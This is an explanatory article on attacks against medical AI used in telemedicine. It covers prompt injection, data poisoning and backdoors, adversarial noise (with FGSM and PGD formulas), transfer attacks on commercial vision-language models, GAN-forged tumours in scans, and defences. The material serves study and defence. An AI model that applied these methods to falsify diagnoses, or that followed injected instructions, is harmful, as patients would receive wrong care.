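# Attacks on medical AI in telemedicine: manipulated diagnoses, stolen models and poisoned advice

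## Where can an attacker reach a remote diagnosis or triage system?

Telemedicine is medical care given at a distance, by video, phone or message, or by sending scans and readings to someone elsewhere. Software now does part of this work, including reading X-rays and photographs of moles, answering patients' questions, and triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and of what kind. Most of this software relies on machine learning. Developers fit a model to many past examples, instead of writing rules for recognising a tumour, and check how it does on new ones. Hospital computers have always been exposed to theft and vandalism, but these models add weaknesses of their own. An attacker who can feed a model the right input, or corrupt the material it learns from, can change its answers without breaking into the hospital's computers.

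Over 80% of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* use AI at work, about double the share in 2023. They mostly use it for paperwork and research summaries, so the figure overstates how often AI is involved in diagnosis. The share is lower worldwide. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% of 2,757 doctors and nurses surveyed by the publisher Elsevier in 118 countries use an AI tool for work. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports from a newer survey that by November 2026 many physicians were also using AI for clinical decisions.

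Patients often go to a chatbot directly. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to an OpenAI figure reported in January 2026 by the Bulgarian newspaper Trud in *ChatGPT търсен най-често за здраве*. Some of them upload test results, scans and doctors' notes, according to *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* in Becker's Hospital Review. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records as well, according to its announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*.

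### How the models turn input into output

A diagnostic classifier takes a medical image or signal and returns a category such as benign or malignant. It processes a photograph of a mole as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. The model multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using millions of parameters (internal settings fixed by training), to produce a score for each category. A threshold then turns the score into an answer. The model does not necessarily rely on the features a dermatologist would use, so a change spread over thousands of pixels, too faint to see in any one of them, can add up to a large change in the score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong answer.

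A large language model (LLM) writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, a short piece of text, and adding it until the answer is complete. The operator's standing instructions (the system prompt, which users normally cannot see), the patient's message and any documents the service has looked up all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Training makes the model favour the operator's instructions, but nothing strictly separates instructions from text that is there only as information. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the operator's.

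A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. One component converts the image into lists of numbers, which the language component processes alongside the words. A VLM can therefore have the weaknesses of both the classifier and the LLM.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a classifier performs when nobody interferes with it. Sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 1,000 people each send in a photograph of a mole, and 100 of them have melanoma. If the classifier flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 855 of the 900 healthy people, its specificity is 95%.

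An attacker now alters all 100 melanoma photographs. The classifier labels 72 of the 90 melanomas it used to catch as benign, along with the 10 it already missed, so sensitivity drops to 18%. Specificity stays at 95% because it depends only on the 900 photographs without melanoma.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended output. Here it is 80% (72 of 90) if we count only the photographs that the classifier had got right, and 82% (82 of 100) if we count every altered photograph, though the classifier had already got ten of those 82 wrong. Studies differ in what they count, so a rate means little without its definition. If the attacker targets only one patient, sensitivity falls from 90% to 89%, which anyone monitoring the system would attribute to chance.

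The ten melanomas that the classifier missed at the start are ordinary errors. Such errors cluster where cases are hard or unlike the training examples, and they can become more common without an attacker. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes how models lose accuracy as hospitals upgrade scanners, change imaging protocols or see different patients. An attacker, by contrast, chooses which cases the model gets wrong. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, stress that the pixel pattern in their example would almost never arise by chance, so a model can be accurate on real patients and still fail when an attacker alters the image.

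An error may harm a patient in the same way as an attack. A former pastor who sued OpenAI in July 2026 claims that ChatGPT told him to stay at home with symptoms that ended in a near-fatal lung clot. His suit alleges negligence and a defective product, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and does not involve an attacker.

### One consultation, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman in a small town has had a cough for six weeks. She describes it to the triage chatbot in her clinic's app and sends readings from a home oxygen sensor. The chatbot advises a chest scan, which an outside imaging centre performs. The scan goes to the hospital's image store and then to a company whose model looks for lung nodules. A radiologist signs the report, and the chatbot explains it to the patient.

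**The phone and the sensor.** The patient, someone with her password, or someone on the network can change what the system receives. *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* notes that an intermediary can intercept or alter readings on their way from a sensor to the clinic. Attacks at this end need no access to the model or to the computers that run it. Some are hard to tell from normal use. Finlayson and colleagues point out that rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

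A **chatbot service** looks like one assistant to the patient but consists of several programs. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a typical service with a web application, a link to the health records, an LLM, outside resources such as translators and medical databases, and an orchestrator, the software that decides which of these to call and passes material between them. An attacker might steal a user's session, tamper with an outside database that the assistant consults, or type hostile instructions as a registered user. If the assistant can open other patients' records, a successful instruction could expose those too. Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed such routes on paper and did not attack a live service. Many of the routes ran through the same few points, which is useful to a defender with a limited budget.

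**The imaging centre and the hospital network.** Scanners send images in a standard format called DICOM to a central image store called a PACS. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested this connection in a working hospital, with its permission. They took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the network, then scanned a medical dummy. The images crossed the network in readable form, even in a transmission that was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes the team had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 members of staff. Anyone who controls such a device can read every scan the scanner sends and alter it before it reaches a radiologist or a model. The test covered one hospital seven years ago, but the team learned by asking that hospitals commonly left such internal traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment could not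 handle encryption.

An attacker can sometimes reach the **image store** over the internet. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 internet scan for services that use DICOM, the standard for medical images. Excluding decoys set up by security researchers, the scan found 3,979 that used no encryption and accepted a connection without a login. Of these, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an outsider could exploit remotely. DICOM includes commands to search by patient name, download images and store new ones, so an open service may let a stranger read records or insert false ones. The team did not confirm this, because for ethical reasons it sent only a harmless test command and never tried to fetch a record. About half of the services had gone offline or moved by April, so the count describes only what was reachable in January.

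**The model provider.** The hospital's software sends the scan to the company through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* notes that cloud services and APIs may increase the exposure of patient data. A customer with a valid account can also send thousands of chosen images, record the answers, and use them to train a copy of the model.

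An attack can also begin before the system is built. Many developers start with a freely available model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on medical data. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that an attacker can edit such a model's parameters before anyone downloads it, planting false medical beliefs without changing its scores on standard tests, so the clinic in the example would have no sign of the tampering.

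**The report and the advice.** A radiologist who reads the scan independently may catch a false result from the model, but if someone altered the scan itself, the radiologist sees the same false image the model received. A chatbot's explanation reaches the patient without such a check. Some assistants can now also take actions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate across healthcare software. Goh and colleagues use the term "excessive agency" for an LLM that has more permissions than its job needs. An attacker who takes control of an assistant with write access can change a patient's record, whereas without that access the damage would be limited to wrong text on a screen.

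### Sorting the attacks

NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the most widely used scheme for classifying attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in the OECD's policy catalogue (2026), the scheme sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge mostly refers to whether the attacker knows the model's internal parameters (white-box access) or doesn't (black-box access).

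| Attack | Moment | Goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: corrupting the material a model learns from. A backdoor is a planted fault that shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger | Training | Wrong output | A way to get material into the training data |
| Tampering with a finished model | Deployment | Wrong output | White-box access to a copy that others will install |
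| Adversarial example | Use | Wrong output | Control of the input; white-box or black-box |
| Corrupting reference material that a model looks up (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) | Use | Wrong output | A way to add or change documents; black-box is enough |
| Prompt injection | Use | Wrong output or exposed patient data | A way to put text or an image before the model; black-box is enough |
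| Model extraction: training a copy on the model's answers | Use | Copied model | Many queries; black-box |
| Membership inference (was this person in the training data?) and model inversion (what hidden attribute does this person have, or what did typical training data look like?) | Use | Exposed patient data | The model's outputs; white-box access helps |

An early medical experiment shows how much access matters. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built a melanoma classifier that was right on 87.6% of clean images. With white-box access, changes invisible to the eye reduced its accuracy to zero. With black-box access, changes worked out on a separately trained model reduced it to 37.9%. The black-box test favored the attacker because the two models shared the same design. A model that the attacker controls and that imitates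 the target is called a surrogate model. Surrogates connect two rows of the table, because a thief who has copied a model can use the copy to prepare adversarial examples for the original.

### Who would attack, and why

Billing fraud is the oldest motive in this literature. The 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues cites an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a classifier's confirmation before paying for surgery, they argue, a dishonest doctor could obtain it by adding invisible noise to photographs of borderline moles. A human auditor would see only a debatable case. An insurer obliged to pay for every confirmed case of diabetic eye disease could likewise push mild cases below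 the threshold for diagnosis.

Fraudsters have easier ways to cheat an insurer than fooling an image classifier. *Artificial intelligence in health insurance fraud detection* lists the common methods, including billing for a costlier service than the one performed, billing for visits that never happened and submitting a claim twice. The 2019 paper by Finlayson and colleagues argues that fraudsters will turn to manipulating images as insurers add checks. If an insurer asks for a photograph, a fraudster will first send one of another patient's mole. Once the insurer checks identities, the fraudster will alter the right patient's photograph instead. The argument is plausible, but it depends on insurers basing payment on such models. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. A later section covers the incidents recorded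 since.

They also describe motives that are less clearly bad. A doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid might learn which phrases get a prescription past an insurer's risk model. A company might alter the scans in a borderline drug trial because it believes in the drug. LLMs make promotion simpler still, since a chatbot that recommends treatments can be used to advertise one. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might gain from manipulating such advice.

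Attackers with no interest in billing may still want to sabotage or extort. Mirsky and colleagues imagine one attacker who adds a tumour to a politician's scan to force a resignation, and another who alters a few scans in a hospital's archive and demands payment to reveal which ones. A competitor might copy a rival's model because that costs less than gathering the data and expertise to build one. Insiders could have any of these motives. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes hypothetical scenarios in which several attackers are staff who already have access to the image store or to the feedback from which a model learns.

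The available evidence is about who attacks hospitals in general. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 groups, malicious programs and campaigns with confirmed health-care targets between 2017 and 2024. They include Chinese state-sponsored groups, which collect information over long periods, and ransomware gangs, which want money fast. The 2024 intrusion at Change Healthcare, a US payments company, affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion.

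Rahi and colleagues also observe that threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations. They argue that the same groups could reach AI systems with the techniques they already use, though part of that mapping is the researchers' own inference. Twelve of the 44 groups work through valid login accounts, which leave the same traces as normal use. A radiologist's stolen login opens the image store whether or not an AI model is connected to it.

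## How can an altered medical image reverse a diagnosis?

An attacker who can change an image before a model reads it can add faint noise or forge a lesion. The noise alters nearly every pixel by an amount too small to see, which changes the model's answer while the image looks the same to a doctor. A forged lesion, such as a tumour added to a scan of a healthy lung, can mislead the doctor as well as the model.

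### The mathematics of faint noise

Developers train a classifier by measuring its error on each example with a number called the loss, then adjusting the parameters to make the loss smaller. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, state the problem like this:

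maximise L(h(x′), y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct diagnosis, h the model and L the loss. ε (epsilon) is the most that any pixel may change. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ordinary image file has 256 grey levels spaced 1/255 apart, so ε = 2/255 allows each pixel to change by up to two levels.

For each pixel, the attacker needs to know whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. The gradient answers this. It is a list with one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training software already computes gradients for the parameters and can do the same for the pixels. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

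x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

The sign is +1 where the gradient is positive and −1 where it is negative, so every pixel's value changes by the maximum allowed amount in the harmful direction.

A linear model shows why such small changes add up. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the image has 224 × 224 grey pixels, which makes 50,176, and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. The model gives a probability of malignancy of 0.88, which corresponds to a score of about 1.99. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 2/255 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by less than 0.0001 on average, but together they lower it by

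50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 3.9

The score drops to about −1.94 and the probability of malignancy to about 0.13. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white, which can only move one way.)

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If all the weights had the same size and each pixel were randomly brightened or darkened, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would be smaller by a factor of 224, the square root of the number of pixels, and the probability would stay at 0.88. Ordinary scanner grain therefore doesn't have this effect.

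Real networks are not linear, and their gradient changes as the pixels change. The stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The best-known version is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of L at xₜ))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π limits each pixel's total change to ε. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/10 each. On photographs of moles, with ε = 1/255, their classifier was correct on 30.0% of images after the one-step attack and 0.4% after PGD.

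### Early results on classifiers

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked the melanoma classifier from the previous section and two others, which looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. These two were right on 91.0% and 94.9% of clean images, respectively, but on none of the images altered with white-box noise. The models also gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%, so a service that refers only uncertain cases to a doctor would not have referred these.

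Ma and colleagues repeated the three tasks with weaker noise. With ε = 1/255, which moves no pixel by more than one grey level, PGD still reduced accuracy to zero on retinas and chest X-rays. They conclude that medical models are easier to attack than models for everyday photographs, where attacks often need ε above 8/255. The comparison is uneven because the photograph attacks had to produce one chosen answer out of many, while a two-way medical classifier has only one possible wrong answer. Their explanation is still plausible. Developers usually apply a large network designed for everyday photographs to a simpler medical task, which makes the loss rise very steeply around each image.

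*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for cancer imaging at ε = 0.004, again about one grey level. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on lung CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. Each lower figure is close to the model's original error rate. This suggests that the noise reversed nearly every answer, right or wrong, so a patient whom the model had diagnosed correctly would almost always have got the opposite result.

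All of these attacks used the target model's own gradient. An outsider usually doesn't have it.

### Why noise made on one model can fool another

An outsider can compute the noise on a surrogate model and send the altered image to the target. The attack works to the extent that the two models respond to the same pixels in the same way. A later section explains how attackers obtain surrogates.

In the linear example, suppose all weights have the same size and the surrogate's weights match the target's in sign on 80% of the pixels. The changes to the other 20% then raise the target's malignancy score instead of lowering it, which leaves 60% of the original shift. The probability of malignancy falls from 0.88 to 0.41, which still reverses the answer if the threshold is one half. If the signs match on only 60% of the pixels, the probability falls to 0.77 and the attack fails.

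Medical models may behave more alike than most. Finlayson and colleagues note that developers built nearly all the successful ones by fine-tuning a small set of public networks, and that scientific publication tends to reveal which network a product uses. Attackers may not need medical images. Joel and colleagues cite earlier work that used non-medical pictures to produce noise that was effective against medical models.

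Attacks can also transfer poorly from one model to another. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested a model that detects malaria parasites in blood cells photographed through a mobile microscope. They had compressed the model to 28 megabytes to fit on a small device. White-box PGD reduced its accuracy from 97.90% to zero, but noise made using a surrogate model reduced it only to 81.00%.

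| Task | Clean images | White-box noise | Noise from a surrogate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | Finlayson and colleagues |
| Collapsed lung, chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | Finlayson and colleagues |
| Melanoma, skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | Finlayson and colleagues |
| Malaria, blood cells | 97.9% | 0% | 81.0% | Hasan and colleagues |

Finlayson and colleagues used surrogates that shared their targets' design, but a real attacker has to guess the design, and the last row shows how much of the effect can disappear. An attacker should not expect a result close to the white-box figure of 0% against a closed service.

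Newer methods try to close this gap. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that noise tends to fit quirks of the surrogate's design and training data that the target doesn't share. Its attack on skin and retina classifiers therefore aims at the features inside the surrogate that contribute most to the correct diagnosis, because different models tend to learn similar features. It also restricts the noise to the lesion, so less of the image changes.

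### Vision-language models in 2026

A VLM has no fixed list of categories, so the attacker attacks its image encoder, the component that turns a picture into lists of numbers. She picks a target picture that shows what she wants the model to describe, then adjusts the noise in the medical image until several surrogate encoders produce nearly the same numbers for both pictures. If the victim's encoder has learned similar features, the language component describes something close to the target. Suitable surrogates are free to download, notably versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

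Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found and partly fixed a weakness in earlier attacks of this kind. Many encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of squares, so shifting the image slightly puts different pixels in each square and changes the gradient almost completely. When two crops of an image shared 60% of their area, their gradients had a similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. An attack that follows one crop at a time therefore keeps changing the direction in which it alters the image.

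Their method averages the gradients from several crops at each step. If the gradient from one crop has variance σ², the average over K crops has a variance of at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

where ρ is the correlation between the parts of the gradient that are peculiar to each crop. When ρ is near zero, ten crops reduce the variance to about a tenth. The part that all the crops have in common survives the averaging, and it is also the part most likely to work on another model.

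With this and other changes, the attack steered GPT-6 Astra towards the target picture in 60% of attempts, up from 40% for the best earlier method. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the success rate rose from 85% to 97%. These results show that current commercial models can still be misled by noise generated using only other models. However, the tests used everyday pictures, so they provide little evidence of how often a diagnosis would change.

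Medical images are harder to alter discreetly, because coloured speckle stands out on a grey scan. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, therefore leave the diagnostically important region untouched. A segmentation model outlines that region, and the noise goes into ten square patches of the remaining background. The attack then adjusts the noise to draw the surrogate's attention away from the lesion and towards the patches. Its target picture is a false diagnosis written on a white background, although no readable words appear in the finished image. (The next section deals with words that a model can read in an image.)

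The study used four versions of CLIP to create the noise, and its 1,000 images included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, mammograms and skin photographs. A language model graded the replies of six vision-language models, giving high marks for a false but plausible finding and low marks for an obvious mistake, such as calling an X-ray an MRI. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 on BioMedLLaMA-Vision, a medical model. It scored just under 0.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, another medical model. In one case, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal.

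These scores are grades, not counts of wrong diagnoses. A simpler test on 100 chest X-rays did count wrong answers, and the attack succeeded on BioMedLLaMA-Vision more than 90% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 resisted better because they reason before answering. That may be right, but the models also differ in their encoders and training, and the experiment does not separate these causes. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that transferred noise also led GPT-4.1, an older model given a radiology-style prompt, to make confident misdiagnoses.

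How visible the noise is depends on its strength, ε, and on the type of image. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and altered images using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures, and treated changes as imperceptible if the index was at least 0.85. All three image types met that threshold at ε = 0.01. At 0.03, CT slices and bowel tissue met it but kidney cells did not, and at 0.05 none did. Ghosh and colleagues used a higher ε of 16/255, or about 0.063, but only in background patches. Three medical interns working under a senior doctor gave the resulting images a quality score of 3.5, against 1.5 for images from an earlier attack. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that a radiologist would miss the changes. Reducing ε to 4/255 weakened the attack, lowering its score on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.74 to 0.43.

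Fime and colleagues simulated five hospitals that train a medical VLM together without sharing patient data. They kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged throughout, which is a sensible way to preserve what it has learned. But anyone can download the same encoder and compute gradients on it, so an attacker starts with white-box access to a large part of the system.

### Forged lesions

Faint noise added to an image can mislead the model but leaves the real disease visible, so it is mainly dangerous where no radiologist checks the model's answer. A forged lesion can mislead the radiologist as well.

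Most research on forgery uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Both improve until the generator's images are hard to tell from real ones. The attacker then keeps only the generator.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained two generators on mammograms from a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center collection of 4,346 images from 1,284 women. One generator added signs of cancer to healthy images, and the other removed them from images of women with confirmed cancer. The team also trained a classifier on the collection and tested it on 438 unseen images.

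The classifier correctly labeled 44 of the 74 cancer images and 319 of the 364 healthy ones. After the forgery, it labeled 42 of those 44 cancer images healthy and 209 of those 319 healthy images cancerous. The forgery therefore reversed 251 of the 363 correct diagnoses (69.1%). Removing a cancer worked far more often (95.5%) than adding one (65.5%).

The study tested only one classifier, a mediocre one that missed 40% of cancers even in unaltered images. Some of the result would probably hold for a better model, though, because a forgery, unlike noise, actually adds or removes the features of a tumour. A model that reads the altered image accurately will therefore give the answer the forger wants. The classifier's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random cancer image above a random healthy one, was 0.82 on real images. On the forgeries it was 0.94, counting each image as what the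 forger meant it to show, so the classifier separated fake cancer from fake healthy tissue more reliably than it separated the real ones.

Five breast-imaging specialists then examined a mixture of 218 real and 218 forged images, knowing that their task was to say whether each one was real. Afterwards they studied 100 real images beside their forged versions and took a second test on new images.

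| Experience in breast imaging | Real images recognised | Fakes recognised | Real images, after training | Fakes, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 94% | 29% | 85% | 30% |
| 13 years | 65% | 51% | 49% | 65% |
| 12 years | 100% | 35% | 97% | 51% |
| 7 years | 94% | 71% | 95% | 70% |
| Under 1 year | 61% | 44% | 65% | 27% |

Experience did not predict how well readers did, and the training had mixed effects. Two readers caught more fakes afterwards, but one of them also mistook many more real images for fakes. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting fakes.

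Even the best result would be hard to use in a clinic. The reader who caught 71% of the fakes also rejected 6% of the real images. If one image in 10,000 were forged, that reader would raise about 600 false alarms for every forged image examined, and would still miss almost a third of the forgeries. However, the test made detection harder by showing readers single images at reduced resolution, without the patient's history or earlier mammograms, either of which might expose a forgery.

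### Forged tumours in lung scans

Mirsky and colleagues first tested radiologists who, unlike the readers in the mammogram study, had no reason to suspect fakes. Their system, CT-GAN, alters only a small part of a three-dimensional lung scan. It cuts out a small cube, blanks the centre, and uses a generator to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One generator, trained on large nodules, adds them to scans, and another, trained on tiny benign nodules, replaces cancers with them. The system then adds noise to match the scanner's grain and puts the cube back. The training data came from a free public collection of 888 scans, and each generator took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

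Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 complete scans. The team had added cancers to 30 of the scans, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 29, 30 and 30 of the 30 patients with added tumours. They declared 28, 27 and 26 of the 30 patients healthy when tumours had been removed from the scans. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise at the site of one removal. A lung-cancer model that had won a million-dollar competition did no better, diagnosing all 30 false cancers and missing 26 of the 30 hidden ones.

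The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The warning helped them detect added tumours, but 60% or 70% still passed as real, depending on which of the paper's two summaries is used. It hardly helped with removals, where the success rate stayed at 87% or 90%. A removed tumour leaves no suspicious nodule for a radiologist to examine. One of the three radiologists learned to recognise a pattern in several of the fakes, so training may help against a particular generator.

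The hospital test described in the previous section was meant to show that an attacker could gain access to the scans. The team entered the radiology department at night, while cleaners had the doors open, and hid its device under a floor panel. The team could then control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

The team tested the two parts of the attack separately, never together on a patient. It intercepted scans of a dummy in a working hospital, and it fooled radiologists with altered scans from a public collection. CT-GAN alters a scan in milliseconds, so it is fast enough to combine the two steps. It is less clear whether the forgery would go undetected through the rest of a patient's care. A biopsy would find no tumour where one had been faked, and an earlier scan may show a tumour that was erased from the new one. Mirsky and colleagues answer that some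 attackers only need to frighten the patient, which is true of the extortion and political plots they imagine but not of most insurance fraud.

### Why not simply replace the scan?

An obvious objection to this work is that someone who can edit a scan can also swap it for one from another patient who has the disease they want diagnosed, without using gradients or generators.

Swapping images has a serious weakness because, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, retinas, X-rays and skin photographs can be nearly as individual as fingerprints. An insurer's software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or with every image the doctor has previously submitted, and flag a mismatch or a repeat. An image altered with noise or a small forgery passes both checks because it still comes from the right patient.

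Mirsky and colleagues tested a cruder method that automatically pasted a real tumour from one scan into another. They gave one radiologist 20 scans, ten of them with pasted tumours, and asked which were fake. The radiologist identified all ten but also marked three genuine scans as fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong grain. The test had only one reader, who knew what to look for, but the readers in the second CT-GAN trial also knew what to look for and still missed most of the forgeries.

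The objection is stronger where nobody keeps earlier images. A new customer of a skin-checking app can send a photograph of someone else's mole, and the app has nothing to compare it with. Someone with full access to a hospital's records could also rewrite the radiologist's report, which is easier than altering the scan. Sophisticated alteration is therefore worth the effort mainly when somebody verifies the patient's identity, a doctor will look at the picture, or the attacker wants to be able to claim later that the case was borderline.

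### What cameras, compression and resizing do to the noise

Most of these experiments feed the altered image directly to the model. Ma and colleagues, for instance, cropped their images to 224 × 224 pixels before adding the noise. In a telemedicine app, the picture may go through a camera, compression and resizing before it reaches the model, any of which can damage a pattern that depends on exact pixel values.

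Rounding can erase very small alterations. Ma and colleagues found that a PGD attack with ε = 0.3/255 left a chest X-ray classifier right on only 0.56% of images. But that change is less than half a grey level, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file with 256 levels rounds every pixel back to its original value. Hospital formats are less protective. CT images have about 4,096 levels (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework*), so they can preserve much finer changes. Mirsky and colleagues add that medical scans are usually sent uncompressed.

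Compression such as JPEG discards fine detail, and this noise is mostly fine detail. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The closest medical evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who passed their altered images through defences that add random noise or compress and rebuild the picture. The attack's score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLLaMA-Vision. The defences weakened the attack but did not stop it, although Ghosh and colleagues had not designed it to withstand them. An attacker who knows that a service shrinks every picture can account for the shrinking when calculating the noise, and look for noise that survives it.

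Cameras are the hardest obstacle for an attacker. When a patient photographs an altered picture on a screen, the angle, focus and lighting change in ways the attacker can't predict exactly. Hospital scanners hold position and exposure nearly constant, which is one reason Finlayson and colleagues consider medicine an easier target than self-driving cars. That argument doesn't apply to a mole photographed at home.

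A visible patch can work under more varied conditions than faint noise. Finlayson and colleagues optimised patches over many positions, rotations and sizes, so that one patch worked on any image. Patches made on a surrogate model reduced accuracy to between 1.4% and 9.7% on the three tasks, whereas patches cut from real images of the target category left it between 67.5% and 92.1%. They suggest that an eye doctor could fix such a patch to the camera lens and make every patient appear ill without altering any files. But they tested the patches only digitally, and anyone who looked at the images would see them.

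None of this protects a service from a patient or middleman who edits the file after the photograph is taken, because the image is then only compressed and resized.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. Alternatively, a separate detector can inspect each image before diagnosis and hold back any that look altered. Joel and colleagues compared the two defences on a test set in which half the images were clean and half carried noise with ε = 0.004. The table gives the share of images that the system diagnosed correctly.

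| | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Neither defence was best in every case, and combining them outperformed the better of the two only on CT. The detector's results are also slightly inflated, because the calculation excludes the altered images it catches. In a clinic, those patients would still need a diagnosis, from a doctor or a new scan.

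Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each altered training image requires its own small attack. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations per image, repeated throughout training. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, which Finlayson and colleagues treat as an ethical problem. If the defence lowers accuracy by two percentage points, 20 more patients in every 1,000 get a wrong answer, whether or not anyone attacks. That loss may be acceptable for a model that approves insurance claims without review, but not for one that assists a radiologist. Adversarial training against noise also offers little protection from forged lesions, because it trains the model to ignore tiny changes, and adding a tumour is a larger one.

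Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors of altered images on the classifier's internal values and reached an AUC above 0.98 against every attack they tried. They explain that ordinary attack noise disturbs regions far from the lesion and produces internal patterns unlike those of any clean medical image. But none of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. Ma and colleagues warned that noise built around the diseased area might be harder to catch, and Li and colleagues have since designed an attack that alters only the lesion. Joel and colleagues' detectors did poorly on very small noise, though such noise also changes fewer diagnoses.

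Some newer defences work while the model is in use and need no retraining. Fime and colleagues tested two on medical VLMs. One adds a counter-disturbance to each incoming image, and the other cleans up the encoder's output before the model uses it. Both reduced the effect of the noise, but the cleaning method was more consistent.

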